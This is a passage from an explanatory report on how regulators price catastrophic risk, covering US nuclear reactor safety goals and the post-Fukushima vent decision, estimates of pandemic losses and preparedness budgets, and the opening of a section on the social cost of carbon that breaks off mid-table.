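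The Commission had first suggested a stricter guideline, under which large releases would happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying to define it.

A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the core damage target would average one such accident a century, with a 33% chance of at least one in 40 years. The historical frequency for the world's light-water reactors, between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 8,000, is somewhat higher than the target. Reactor designers have since adopted a target of 1 in 100,000 for new plants. In 1990 the Commission praised the industry for this but refused to make it a requirement.

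### Averages, aims and sabotage

The Commission decided to compare the goals with mean estimates, which makes a plant look worse when analysts are unsure about it. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The most likely value is ten times better than the target of 1 in 10,000, but the mean is 1.09 in 10,000, so the plant narrowly misses. The mean protects against uncertainty only if analysts include the bad case and give it enough weight. The Commission told its staff to examine the uncertainties as well as the mean.

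Doubt about the estimates is also the main reason the goals are not binding. In 1990 the Commission said that the results of risk assessments were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A plant must comply with the NRC's regulations whether or not it meets the goals, and the Commission decides case by case whether the plant provides adequate protection. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, notes that the 1986 statement was not a regulation but influenced the guidelines for ordering upgrades.

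The advisory committee wanted the goals to have a firmer role and proposed that the NRC use them to judge its regulations as a whole, by checking whether the plants built under those regulations met the goals. The NRC would then not have to rely on a doubtful risk estimate for any single plant, although errors common to all the risk assessments would remain.

The goals had little effect at first. The NRC spent two years testing a 1983 version against some of its past decisions and found them generally consistent with it. By 1990, a review of sample plants had found that they were safer than the health objectives required. The Commission was unsure whether this meant its regulations were too strict.

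The goals exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The Commission said in 1983 that it had no basis for measuring those risks and that it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. This is more honest than inventing a probability, but comparing a plant's estimated risk with the goals treats the risk of attack as zero. The omission could be serious, because an attacker can disable several safeguards at once, and the safeguards that lower the estimated risk most are those unlikely to fail together by accident.

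### What a person-rem is worth

The safety goals do not determine how much an operator should pay to reduce risk further, so the NRC puts a price on radiation dose. The price is per person-rem, a unit for the total dose that a group of people receives. If 1,000 people receive 0.01 rem each, the total is 10 person-rem, the same as if 10 people received 1 rem each.

Adding doses in this way assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, however small the dose is. Under this assumption, the NRC can multiply the value of a statistical life by the risk of death per person-rem. The NRC (2022) describes how it calculated the two most recent values:

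| | 1995 | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $3 million | $9.0 million, in 2014 dollars |
| Risk per person-rem | 0.00073 | 0.00058 |
| Product | $2,190 | $5,220 |
| Value the NRC adopted | $2,000 | $5,200 |

The value of a life tripled, but the value of a person-rem rose by a factor of only 2.6, partly because the new risk coefficient was about 20% lower. The two coefficients measure slightly different things, because the older one covers a broader category of radiation effects and the newer one is based on the EPA's estimate of cancer deaths. The NRC now keeps two significant digits because rounding to the nearest $1,000 had cut 9% from the earlier person-rem value.

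Earlier prices varied even more. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed $100 per person-rem in 1981, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. The Commission adopted $1,000 per person-rem for trial use in 1983. That price implied $10 million per life under the Forum's estimate of radiation risk, but only about $1.4 million under the risk coefficient the NRC used in 1995. A regulator can therefore change the implied value of a life considerably by revising its estimate of radiation risk, even if the price stays the same.

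The losses covered by the price also changed. In 1985 a group of senior NRC staff concluded that $1,000 per person-rem was high enough to cover damage to property outside the plant as well as harm to health. The $2,000 value that replaced it covered only health, and analysts had to estimate property damage separately.

### Putting an upgrade through the backfit rule

The price matters most under the backfit rule, which limits the NRC's power to order changes at plants it has already approved. Unless an exception applies, a change must substantially increase the protection of public health and safety or of national security, and the added protection must justify the cost. The main exceptions are for changes needed to comply with existing rules or to provide adequate protection. The NRC cannot consider cost when a change is needed for adequate protection.

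NRC staff usually judge whether an increase in safety is "substantial" by the change in core damage frequency. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly qualifies. A reduction that large is possible only at a plant whose core damage frequency starts at or above the target, so at safer plants the staff must justify smaller gains. They look more closely at a plant whose containment has more than a 1 in 10 chance of failing early after core damage.

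A hypothetical plant has 25 years left to run and a core damage frequency of 1.5 in 10,000. The operator could spend $20 million to add a pump of a different design, which would lower the frequency to 0.5 in 10,000. An accident would expose the public to a total of 2 million person-rem and cause $5 billion of damage, including the cost of cleaning up and replacing the lost electricity.

The pump reduces the accident frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year, enough to count as substantial. On average, it avoids 200 person-rem a year, worth $1.04 million at $5,200 per person-rem, and $500,000 a year in other damage. The total benefit is $1.54 million a year.

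NRC analysts convert a constant yearly benefit to a present value by multiplying it by (1 − e^(−rT))/r, where r is the discount rate and T is the number of years left. Over 25 years, the factor is 17.6 at 3% and 11.8 at 7%. At 3%, the pump's benefits come to $27.1 million, more than its cost.

| Value of a person-rem | Benefits discounted at 3% | Benefits discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $15.8 million | $10.6 million |
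| $5,200 | $27.1 million | $18.2 million |

The $20 million pump passes in only one of the four cases. The reduction in accident frequency matters even more. If the true reduction were 1 in 100,000, the highest figure in the table would fall to $2.7 million, and the NRC has acknowledged errors of about that size in its risk assessments. An operator who wants to avoid an upgrade and an official who wants to require one can therefore each find a defensible calculation to support their position.

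### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident led to a test of these rules. At the time, the United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, which are relatively small. The damaged reactors in Japan had Mark I containments. In an accident, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure until a small containment breaks. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but if the fuel has melted, radioactive material escapes through the vent.

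In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of all 31 reactors to install reliable vents, mainly to help prevent core damage. Staff then considered two upgrades. One would make the vents work after the fuel had melted, at about $2 million per reactor. The other would add a filter to trap most of the radioactive material, at about $15 million. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, prepared in 2012, estimated the costs and benefits per reactor with a 3% discount rate and the old value of $2,000 per person-rem:

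| Present value per reactor | Stronger vents | Stronger vents with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose avoided, public and workers | $0.16 million | $0.31 million |
| Damage avoided outside the plant | $0.35 million | $0.60 million |
| Damage avoided at the plant | $0.27 million | $0.43 million |
| Cost | $2.03 million | $16.13 million |
| Net loss | $1.25 million | $14.8 million |

Staff estimated that filters would reduce the average public dose from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem per reactor-year. The public-health benefit of that 8.2 person-rem reduction is worth $16,400 a year, or about $290,000 over the plants' remaining 25 years. If an accident happened, the avoided dose would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the estimated benefit is small because staff put the accident frequency at 1 in 50,000 a year.

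Neither upgrade passed at that frequency. The accident would have to be 2.6 times as likely for the stronger vents to pay for themselves, and 12 times as likely for the filters. When staff tried a frequency ten times higher, the vents produced a net gain of $5.7 million, but the filters still lost $2.7 million. The newer value of $5,200 per person-rem would not have made the filters pass either, because it raises their total benefit only from $1.3 million to about $1.8 million.

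The size of the release made more difference. In one scenario where pressure broke the containment, staff estimated $850 million of damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation where water pools and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material, total economic costs reached $33 billion. Avoiding a loss of that size would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, and the radiation dose avoided in a similarly pessimistic case would be worth another $2.8 million. Together, these benefits come close to the full cost of the filters without any increase in the accident's frequency.

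Staff recommended the filters anyway. The advisory committee had told them that the cost-benefit analysis did not justify further measures, but it agreed that reactors with small containments needed extra protection because the estimates were so uncertain. The committee preferred a standard for how much radioactive material owners had to trap, with owners free to choose the equipment. In the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2012), staff agreed that defence in depth was the primary reason to act but still thought filters were the best overall approach.

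On 19 March 2013 the Commission ordered the stronger vents but not the filters (NRC, 2013). It also gave staff a year to prepare the technical case for a rule on filtering. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius) later gave the Commission a draft of that case. In 2015 the Commission ended the work without requiring filters.

The calculation did not settle the matter by itself, since the Commission ordered the vents despite a net loss of $1.25 million per reactor. But the two upgrades' losses differed greatly. The estimated accident frequency could easily be off by a factor of 2.6, so it was reasonable for the Commission to treat the vents as worth their price. An error of a factor of 12 is possible but harder to assume, especially when acting on that assumption would cost the industry about $500 million.

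### Land that nobody can live on

The most persistent criticism of the safety goals is that they count only deaths. Radioactive material can make towns and farmland unusable for years even if everyone escapes in time. In 1997, NRC staff acknowledged that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major harm to society, and that no safety goal covered it.

Evacuation widens the gap. When people leave quickly and stay away, their doses fall and the plant does better on both health objectives, but the cost of abandoned homes and businesses rises. The 2012 analysis of vents assumed that people would return once the expected dose fell below a limit such as 0.5 rem a year, and noted that keeping them away longer would reduce radiation exposure but increase economic damage.

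Suppose 50,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant that exactly meets the cancer objective. The expected toll is 0.1 cancer deaths a year, or $900,000 at $9 million per life. Suppose the plant also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion in lost land, relocation and closed businesses. That adds an expected economic loss of $1 million a year. The goals limit the loss of life but not the economic loss, which is slightly larger in this example.

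Some of the disruption would occur far from the plant. Fukushima led Japan to shut down reactors that the accident had not touched, and the country had to replace their electricity. In 1985 the group of senior NRC staff recommended counting only the economic value of lost rivers, burial grounds, parks and endangered species, because the rest of the loss was too hard to quantify. The advisory committee had wanted to give extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the 1986 statement does not.

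The NRC has reconsidered the issue several times. In 2000 staff thought a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but they advised against it because predictions of severe accidents were uncertain and the tools for estimating contamination far from a plant were weak. They suggested a general statement about protecting the environment instead, but the Commission declined to issue the revised policy. After Fukushima the advisory committee supported exploring a policy on property damage, though three members preferred only to update the existing guidance. In March 2013, a day after its decision on vents, the Commission chose to update the guidance. It said economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection of health and safety.

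Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving land out, because analysts use many of the same models of release and weather to estimate cancer deaths. A better argument for the NRC is that the law directs it to protect health and safety and does not mention a tolerable level of economic loss. The NRC's cost-benefit analyses also include property damage. In the vent analysis, avoided damage outside the plant was the largest single benefit of either upgrade. But the NRC uses those analyses only to help decide whether to order an improvement. If no improvement is worth its cost, an operator can keep running a plant with a very large expected economic loss.

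### New rules for new reactors

The role of the health objectives has become less certain for new designs. Core damage frequency suits a reactor with solid fuel and a large containment building, but it means little for a design whose fuel is already liquid. After a 2019 law on advanced reactors, the NRC began writing Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that would work for any reactor technology.

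In a 2023 draft, NRC staff wrote the two health objectives into the rule, which would have made them legal requirements rather than aims. The Commission had staff remove them. Under the version it proposed on 30 October 2024, each applicant would propose its own measure of overall risk and a target for it, and the NRC would decide whether to accept them. The NRC (2026) counted 915 comments in 152 submissions on the proposal. It finished the rule in March 2026.

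Letting applicants propose the measure avoids forcing an unsuitable one on a new design, but it also makes plants harder to compare and gives a company a reason to choose the measure that makes its reactor look best. The old objectives may survive in practice, since the industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 already tests designs against 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, and applicants who use it have a measure that the NRC knows well.

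A second change could affect the price of radiation. Executive Order 14300, which Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to revise its regulations and reconsider the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose at every level. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its radiation rules, which do not bind operators until it issues a final version. The order sets a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules.

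The assumption matters because most of the people exposed in a reactor accident would receive small doses. If a million people receive 0.2 rem each, the total is 200,000 person-rem. At $5,200 per person-rem, that is a loss of $1.04 billion, or about 116 deaths. If the NRC instead treated doses below 1 rem as harmless, it would count no health benefit from an upgrade that prevented this exposure.

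## Pandemics: extrapolating from past outbreaks to a preparedness budget

Pandemics, unlike reactor meltdowns, have left a long record of losses. The 1918 influenza killed at least 20 million people. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) counts six milder influenza pandemics since the 1700s, each of which killed 0.03% to 0.08% of the world's population.

The record still falls short of actuarial data because it contains so few of the worst events. One influenza pandemic like that of 1918 in three centuries is too little evidence to tell whether to expect another every 100 years or every 1,000. The death counts are also poor. Estimates for 1918 range from 20 million to 100 million, and Marani, Katul and colleagues found usable death tolls for only 182 of the 395 epidemics they listed between 1600 and 1945 (*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, 2021).

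Analysts have gone beyond this record by fitting a curve to past outbreaks and extending it past the largest one, or by simulating outbreaks that have never happened. Both methods produce an exceedance curve, a graph of the yearly probability that losses exceed each amount.

### How to read an exceedance curve

These points come from the simulations in Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, and cover influenza and new coronaviruses:

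| Deaths worldwide | Yearly chance of at least that many | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 16 years |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 24 years |
| 35 million | 2% | 50 years |
| 68 million | 1% | 100 years |
| 220 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The intervals can be misleading. If the risk stays constant, a yearly chance of 4.2% means a 35% chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years and a 66% chance in 25 years.

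The area under the curve is the expected yearly death toll, because each slice of a million deaths adds a million times the yearly chance of a pandemic that reaches it. For example, the chance of a pandemic reaching the slice between 34 and 35 million deaths is about 2% a year, so that slice adds about 20,000 expected deaths. The slices up to 220 million add up to about 2.4 million deaths a year, and still larger pandemics bring the total to the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues report.

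Much of that area comes from events larger than anyone alive has seen. Only 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks killed more than 50 million people, but they caused 68% of the deaths. In most years the toll would be close to zero.

### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

Marani and colleagues measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. They left out epidemics that were still active, such as HIV/AIDS, and those after 1945, because vaccines and drugs had cut many of them short. The intensities of the rest closely followed a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve often used for extreme events. In its upper tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

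The method uses the long historical record to estimate the distribution of epidemic sizes, but uses only the years 2000 to 2019 to estimate the frequency of epidemics, which has varied ninefold over the centuries. It therefore assumes that a modern epidemic, once it starts, is as likely to become enormous as one that started before antibiotics.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the same method. The data include an epidemic in 7 of the 20 most recent years, or 35%. About 38% of epidemics are intense enough to lie on the fitted curve, and about 7% of those are at least as intense as COVID-19, which killed roughly 0.32 people per thousand a year. Multiplying the three percentages gives a yearly chance of about 1%, or one such pandemic every 105 years.

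Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 would occur every 59 years and one like 1918 every 400. The notes to their data file, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), mention an error in the computer code, and *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) raised the intervals to 129 and 879 years. The original error bars for the first interval, 55 to 64 years, were far below the corrected value because they accounted for errors in the historical death counts but not in the analysis.

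The summary box of the corrected article still gives the old 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19. The corrected figure is 17%, but it refers to an uncontained COVID-19 with eight times as many deaths as the actual pandemic. A pandemic of COVID-19's actual intensity, at a rate of one in 129 years, has a 54% chance of occurring during a 100-year life.

Fan and colleagues fitted a different curve, for influenza alone. They had historical data for moderate pandemics but relied on results from an earlier insurance-industry model for severe ones. The tail of their curve falls faster, so a pandemic ten times as severe is about 21 times as rare. They estimated an average of 720,000 deaths a year and concluded that preparation should concentrate on influenza, but the pandemic that began two years later was caused by a coronavirus.

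### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav and colleagues thought past outbreaks were too small a sample of what could happen, so they built a model to simulate more. The model starts each outbreak in a particular place and draws values for how easily the pathogen spreads and how often it kills. It then moves infected people along real travel routes and counts deaths until transmission stops. It also simulates government responses, which work better in well-prepared countries. The researchers used the model to generate 100,000 versions of the coming year, which together contained millions of outbreaks.

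They put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year, or about even odds over 25 years. This is hard to reconcile with their own curve, which gives a 4.5% yearly chance of a pandemic with at least 8 million deaths, more than the 6.5 million reported deaths they cite for COVID-19. On that curve, a 2% to 3% chance corresponds to roughly 22 to 35 million deaths. True deaths from COVID-19 were much higher than reported deaths, which may explain some of the gap, but even the 21.3 million that Glennerster's team uses is slightly below that range.

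The model also omits bioterrorism, laboratory accidents and pathogens still unknown to science, which is why the paper describes its results as a lower bound. The confidence intervals reflect only random variation among simulated years, not uncertainty about the model itself. Outsiders cannot check much of the model because most of the code and data are proprietary. The paper acknowledges that the far end of the curve depends on how societies would behave in a massive pandemic, when they might impose a much stricter quarantine or collapse.

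### A tenfold disagreement

| Estimate | Diseases | Yearly chance of a COVID-19-scale pandemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | Not given | 720,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | All in the historical record | 1 in 129 | Not given |
| Glennerster and colleagues | All in the historical record | 1 in 105 | About 240,000 |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza and new coronaviruses | 1 in 33 to 1 in 50 | 2.5 million |

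The figure of 240,000 deaths comes from dividing Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of mortality losses in the base year, about $311 billion, by the $1.3 million at which they value each life. They do not state the figure themselves.

One reason for the gap is that they cut off their curve at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, the highest credible estimate for 1918. Without the cut-off, the expected toll rises to about 590,000, still less than a quarter of the simulated figure.

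Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how often large outbreaks start. The historical method uses two decades in which epidemics were unusually rare and assumes that this will continue. The simulations include modern air travel and weak governance in some countries. The two methods also count COVID-19 deaths differently. The historical method ranks a pandemic by its average deaths per year, so three bad years count as one year with the average number of deaths, whereas the simulations count every death until transmission stops.

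The record since 1900 fits the lower estimate somewhat better but doesn't rule out either. Leaving aside HIV/AIDS, only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 have killed the equivalent of at least 10 million people in today's population. At 4.2% a year, we would expect about five such pandemics, and the chance of two or fewer would be around 10%. At one every 105 years, we would expect about one, and the chance of two or more would be around 33%. The risk may have risen as people travel more and come into closer contact with wildlife.

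### From deaths to dollars

Fan and colleagues valued the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Earlier studies had counted only lost income, which averaged about $80 billion a year. Nearly all the increase came from valuing the lives lost. As a share of national income, the loss ranged from 0.3% in rich countries to 1.6% in lower-middle-income ones.

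Glennerster and colleagues arrived at $712 billion a year, of which deaths make up 73%, lost output 16% and lost schooling 11%. This is the constant yearly sum with the same present value as the expected losses, which they assume grow with income per person, at 1.6% a year. By their formula, the expected loss for the coming year is about $427 billion. They multiply that loss by r/(r − 1.6%), where r is the discount rate, to get the constant sum. The multiplier is 1.67 at their rate of 4%, but would be 5 at a rate of 2%.

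| Assumption changed | Constant yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion |
| Value of a life cut to $1 million | $592 billion |
| No cut-off below human extinction | $1,486 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $2,136 billion |

The discount rate therefore matters more here than anything assumed about viruses. (An earlier version of the work, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, put the loss at $800 billion a year.)

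The estimate of lost output rests on five epidemics, three of which (SARS, Ebola and Zika) were tiny compared with the other two, COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. The fitted line matches the three small epidemics well but the two large ones badly. It implies a loss of 1.2% of world output a year for COVID-19, compared with an estimated 3.6%, and 4.7% for the 1918 influenza, compared with an estimated 2.0%. COVID-19 did more economic damage than the 1918 influenza with far fewer deaths, perhaps because governments and individuals did more to avoid infection.

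The $500 billion and $427 billion estimates are close largely by coincidence, so neither study confirms the other. Fan's team expected three times as many deaths as the other study but valued each at less than half as much, roughly $580,000 on average. If the 2.5 million deaths from the simulations were valued at $1.3 million each, the loss would exceed $3 trillion a year.

### What $15 billion a year would have to achieve

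In 2021 a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies called for an extra $15 billion a year in international spending on preparedness, for at least five years. Lawrence Summers, who co-wrote *Pandemic risk*, was one of its three chairs. The panel based the sum on the cost of filling gaps in surveillance, health systems and vaccine supply, not on a share of an expected loss.

If a pandemic that costs $10 trillion has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. Spending $15 billion a year on preparedness is then worthwhile if it reduces that loss by at least 7.5%, whether by making pandemics rarer or less damaging. A $10 trillion loss is realistic, since the International Monetary Fund estimated the shortfall in output from COVID-19 alone at $13.8 trillion.

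| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic | Expected loss a year | Share the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, about one in 129 years | $80 billion | 19% |
| 2% | $200 billion | 7.5% |
| 4.2% | $420 billion | 3.6% |

The disagreement over probability changes the required share by a factor of five, but 19% is not an absurd target for a programme that detects outbreaks earlier and delivers vaccines sooner. It is harder to show that a given laboratory or stockpile would remove any particular share, and an exceedance curve contains no information about that.

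Glennerster and colleagues estimated a preparedness budget for one measure, the capacity to make vaccines. After scientists detected COVID-19, manufacturers took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Most of the delay came from building up production, not from discovering or approving a vaccine. They proposed spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards so that factories could supply 70% of the world within six months.

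The researchers compared it with waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible. The net gain was more than $500 billion, after allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them. To be cautious, they counted benefits only from the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19. That pandemic has an expected cost of $8.4 trillion in present value, so the gain is about 6% of the expected cost.

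Companies are unlikely to build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments also have a reason to free ride, because a country that builds factories in advance leaves more of the emergency supply for other countries. Even so, the United States would gain an estimated $61 billion by acting alone.

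Loss estimates can guide a vaccine budget even when the probability of a pandemic is unknown. *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 1999) estimated that the next influenza pandemic would cost the country $71 billion to $167 billion, excluding disruption to commerce. Vaccinating every age group saved money at $21 per person, but at $62, vaccinating people at low risk could cost more than it saved. Officials can use these results to decide whom to vaccinate once a pandemic arrives, but not how much to spend preparing for one.

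The White House made a much larger request in September 2021. Its plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines. In March 2022 President Biden's budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years. Congress did not fund either plan.

### Money before and after outbreaks

Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an emergency and lose interest when it ends. Emergency funding in the United States fits the first half of the description:

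| Threat | Main emergency money from Congress |
|---|---|
| Avian influenza, 2005–06 | $6.1 billion |
| Swine influenza, 2009 | About $7.7 billion |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | $8.3 billion in the first bill, then trillions |

We can't conclude from these sums alone that legislators ignored the estimated risk. Once an outbreak has begun, its probability is 100%, so it is sensible for a government to spend more. A new outbreak is also evidence about future ones. When the simulation team added recent Ebola outbreaks to the historical data, the estimated tail grew heavier.

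Spending between emergencies is a better test. The main federal grant for preparing hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Nothing in the research on pandemics suggested that the risk had halved. In 2016, while Congress argued over Zika, the Obama administration moved about $510 million out of the Ebola fund to fight it.

The choice of disease also looks more like a response to the news than to expected deaths. In the simulations, Ebola and similar fevers cause about 26,000 deaths a year, roughly 1% of the toll from respiratory pandemics. The 2014 money could still have been justified, since early action may have prevented a much larger epidemic. The avian influenza money is an exception to the pattern, because Congress approved it for a pandemic that had not started and never did.

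Even the panic over COVID-19 did not produce a lasting preparedness budget. The G20 panel proposed a global fund of $10 billion a year. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund in 2022 on the basis of that proposal, but by the end of 2023 the fund had raised about $2 billion in total. Its first round of grants came to $338 million.

The United States then cut back on pandemic preparedness. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance abroad. It also tried to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, though a court blocked part of the cancellation. In August the administration began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus, so the decision went against the case for building capacity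 in advance. The country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026.

The lack of probabilities that officials could use, which Madhav's team partly blames for the neglect, does not fully explain it. Fan's team published an expected loss of $500 billion a year before COVID-19, and several larger estimates followed, yet the big funding requests still failed. A better exceedance curve would not remove the other obstacles: the benefits of preparing are invisible when it works, go largely to other countries, and may arrive after the officials who paid for them have left office.

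### What investors charged for pandemic risk

In 2017 a World Bank bond sale showed what private investors would charge to carry some of the risk. Buyers of the $320 million of bonds would lose principal if a pandemic met certain conditions, and that money would go to poor countries. In return, investors received the London interbank rate plus a margin, paid for by Japan and Germany.

| | Class A | Class B |
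|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Main risks | Influenza and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and other fevers |
| Margin a year | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Principal lost in 2020 | $37.5 million | $95 million |

The margin gives an upper limit on the loss that investors expected. An investor who wanted no reward for bearing risk would accept 11.1% a year if a total loss came once every nine years. Real investors want a reward, so they must have thought a total loss less likely than that. The bonds paid out on outbreaks much smaller than COVID-19, so their price is not a market estimate of the chance of another pandemic on that scale. Investors also relied on a risk model from AIR Worldwide, a company that estimates catastrophe losses for insurers, so the price was not independent of the modellers.

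For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only after 12 weeks had passed, cases were growing fast enough, and at least 2,500 people had died in the eligible countries, at least 20 of them outside the country where the outbreak began. COVID-19 met the conditions in April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Together with related insurance contracts, the bonds paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million per country.

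The main complaint was that the bonds paid out too slowly. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the scheme required too many deaths before it paid out, when money does the most good early in an outbreak. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the bonds, because too few of them died in a second country.

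Critics also said that investors had been paid too much. The margins came to about $25 million a year, so the $132.5 million that bondholders lost equaled just over five years of payments, and the bonds had run for less than three years. The payout therefore exceeded what donors had paid, but only because a pandemic occurred before the bonds expired in July 2020.

Strict conditions made the bonds cheaper and left little room for argument over whether to pay. A scheme that paid after the first few dozen deaths would have paid more often, and investors would have charged more for it. The World Bank planned a second issue but dropped it in 2020. The scheme covered at most $425 million, less than a thousandth of the yearly loss that Fan's team had estimated.

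## Climate change: the social cost of carbon

Modellers who estimate pandemic losses can start from past pandemics, but nobody has a record of what a planet three or four degrees warmer would cost a modern economy. Governments have mostly avoided pricing that whole outcome. They have instead estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies began to use such figures regularly in 2008, and the main official values have since ranged from $1 to $190 a tonne.

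### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon in four steps. A climate model converts projected emissions into temperatures. An equation called the damage function estimates the lost crops, flooded buildings and deaths those temperatures would cause. Economists put a money value on that harm, then discount it to the year of the emissions. They run all four steps twice, once with baseline emissions and once with an extra pulse, and divide the difference in damage by the tonnes in the pulse.

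By the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific assessment body, emitting 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.00045°C, and most of that warming lasts for centuries. Suppose the world settles at 2°C of warming, where damage costs 1% of world output, and that damage rises with the square of the warming. At 2°C, damage then grows by one percentage point of output per degree, so the extra 0.00045°C costs 0.00045% of output. If the world produces $100 trillion a year, that is $450 million a year, or 45 cents a year for each tonne emitted.

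A loss of 45 cents a year forever has a present value of $15 at a discount rate of 3% and $22.50 at 2%. If output grows by 1% a year and the loss grows with it, the values become $22.50 and $45. All four figures double if warming settles at 4°C instead of 2°C, because an extra degree does twice as much harm at 4°C as at 2°C.

### What a rule-writer does with the price

Under the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), agencies multiply the tonnes of carbon dioxide that a rule avoids each year by that year's price per tonne, discount the results and add them up. Suppose an efficiency standard for refrigerators costs $900 million and avoids 10 million tonnes. Its climate benefit is $210 million at $21 a tonne, $510 million at $51 and $1.9 billion at $190, so it exceeds the cost only at the highest price.

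An official writing a refrigerator standard does not have to estimate the chance that an ice sheet collapses, because one such rule barely changes it. The working group warned that this approach works only for rules with a small effect on global emissions, and it left open whether the price suits larger policies. The modellers still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and they build that judgement into the damage function, where the official cannot easily see it.

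Federal agencies included the social cost of carbon in their analyses of more than 60 major regulations, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022). It is less clear whether the price changed those regulations. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal rules issued since 2008 and reported in 2015 that valuing carbon generally did not change whether the chosen policy was better than doing nothing. Many of those rules saved enough fuel or prevented enough ordinary air pollution to justify their costs without it.

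### Why the figure moved

Before 2010, agencies chose their own values for the social cost of carbon. In one fuel-economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, while the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20 for domestic damage. To make the values consistent, the working group ran three existing models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, and weighted them equally. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the average was $5 at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. The group added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile of the estimates at a 3% discount rate, to represent damage much worse than expected.

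| Year set | Main value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | Worldwide | 2%, declining over time |

The 2010 value of $21 is for a tonne emitted that year, while the others are for a tonne emitted in 2020, and each is in the prices of its time. These differences account for much of the apparent rise from $21 to $51. The working group's 2010 method already gave $26 for a tonne emitted in 2020, because an extra tonne does more harm in a warmer and richer world. New versions of the three models raised this to about $42, and adjusting for inflation brought it to $51.

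The first Trump administration kept those models but counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the value at a 3% discount rate from about $50 to $7. It also raised the discount rate to 7%, which cut the value again to $1. It made both changes without new evidence about the climate.

The Biden administration returned to the older worldwide values, adjusted for inflation, while it prepared new ones. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the three models with newer components, including three damage functions whose results it averaged. For 2020 emissions, the average was $120 at a starting discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

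Rennert's team built one of the models EPA used and measured the effect of each update, starting from a recent version of DICE:

| Change | Value before | Value after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
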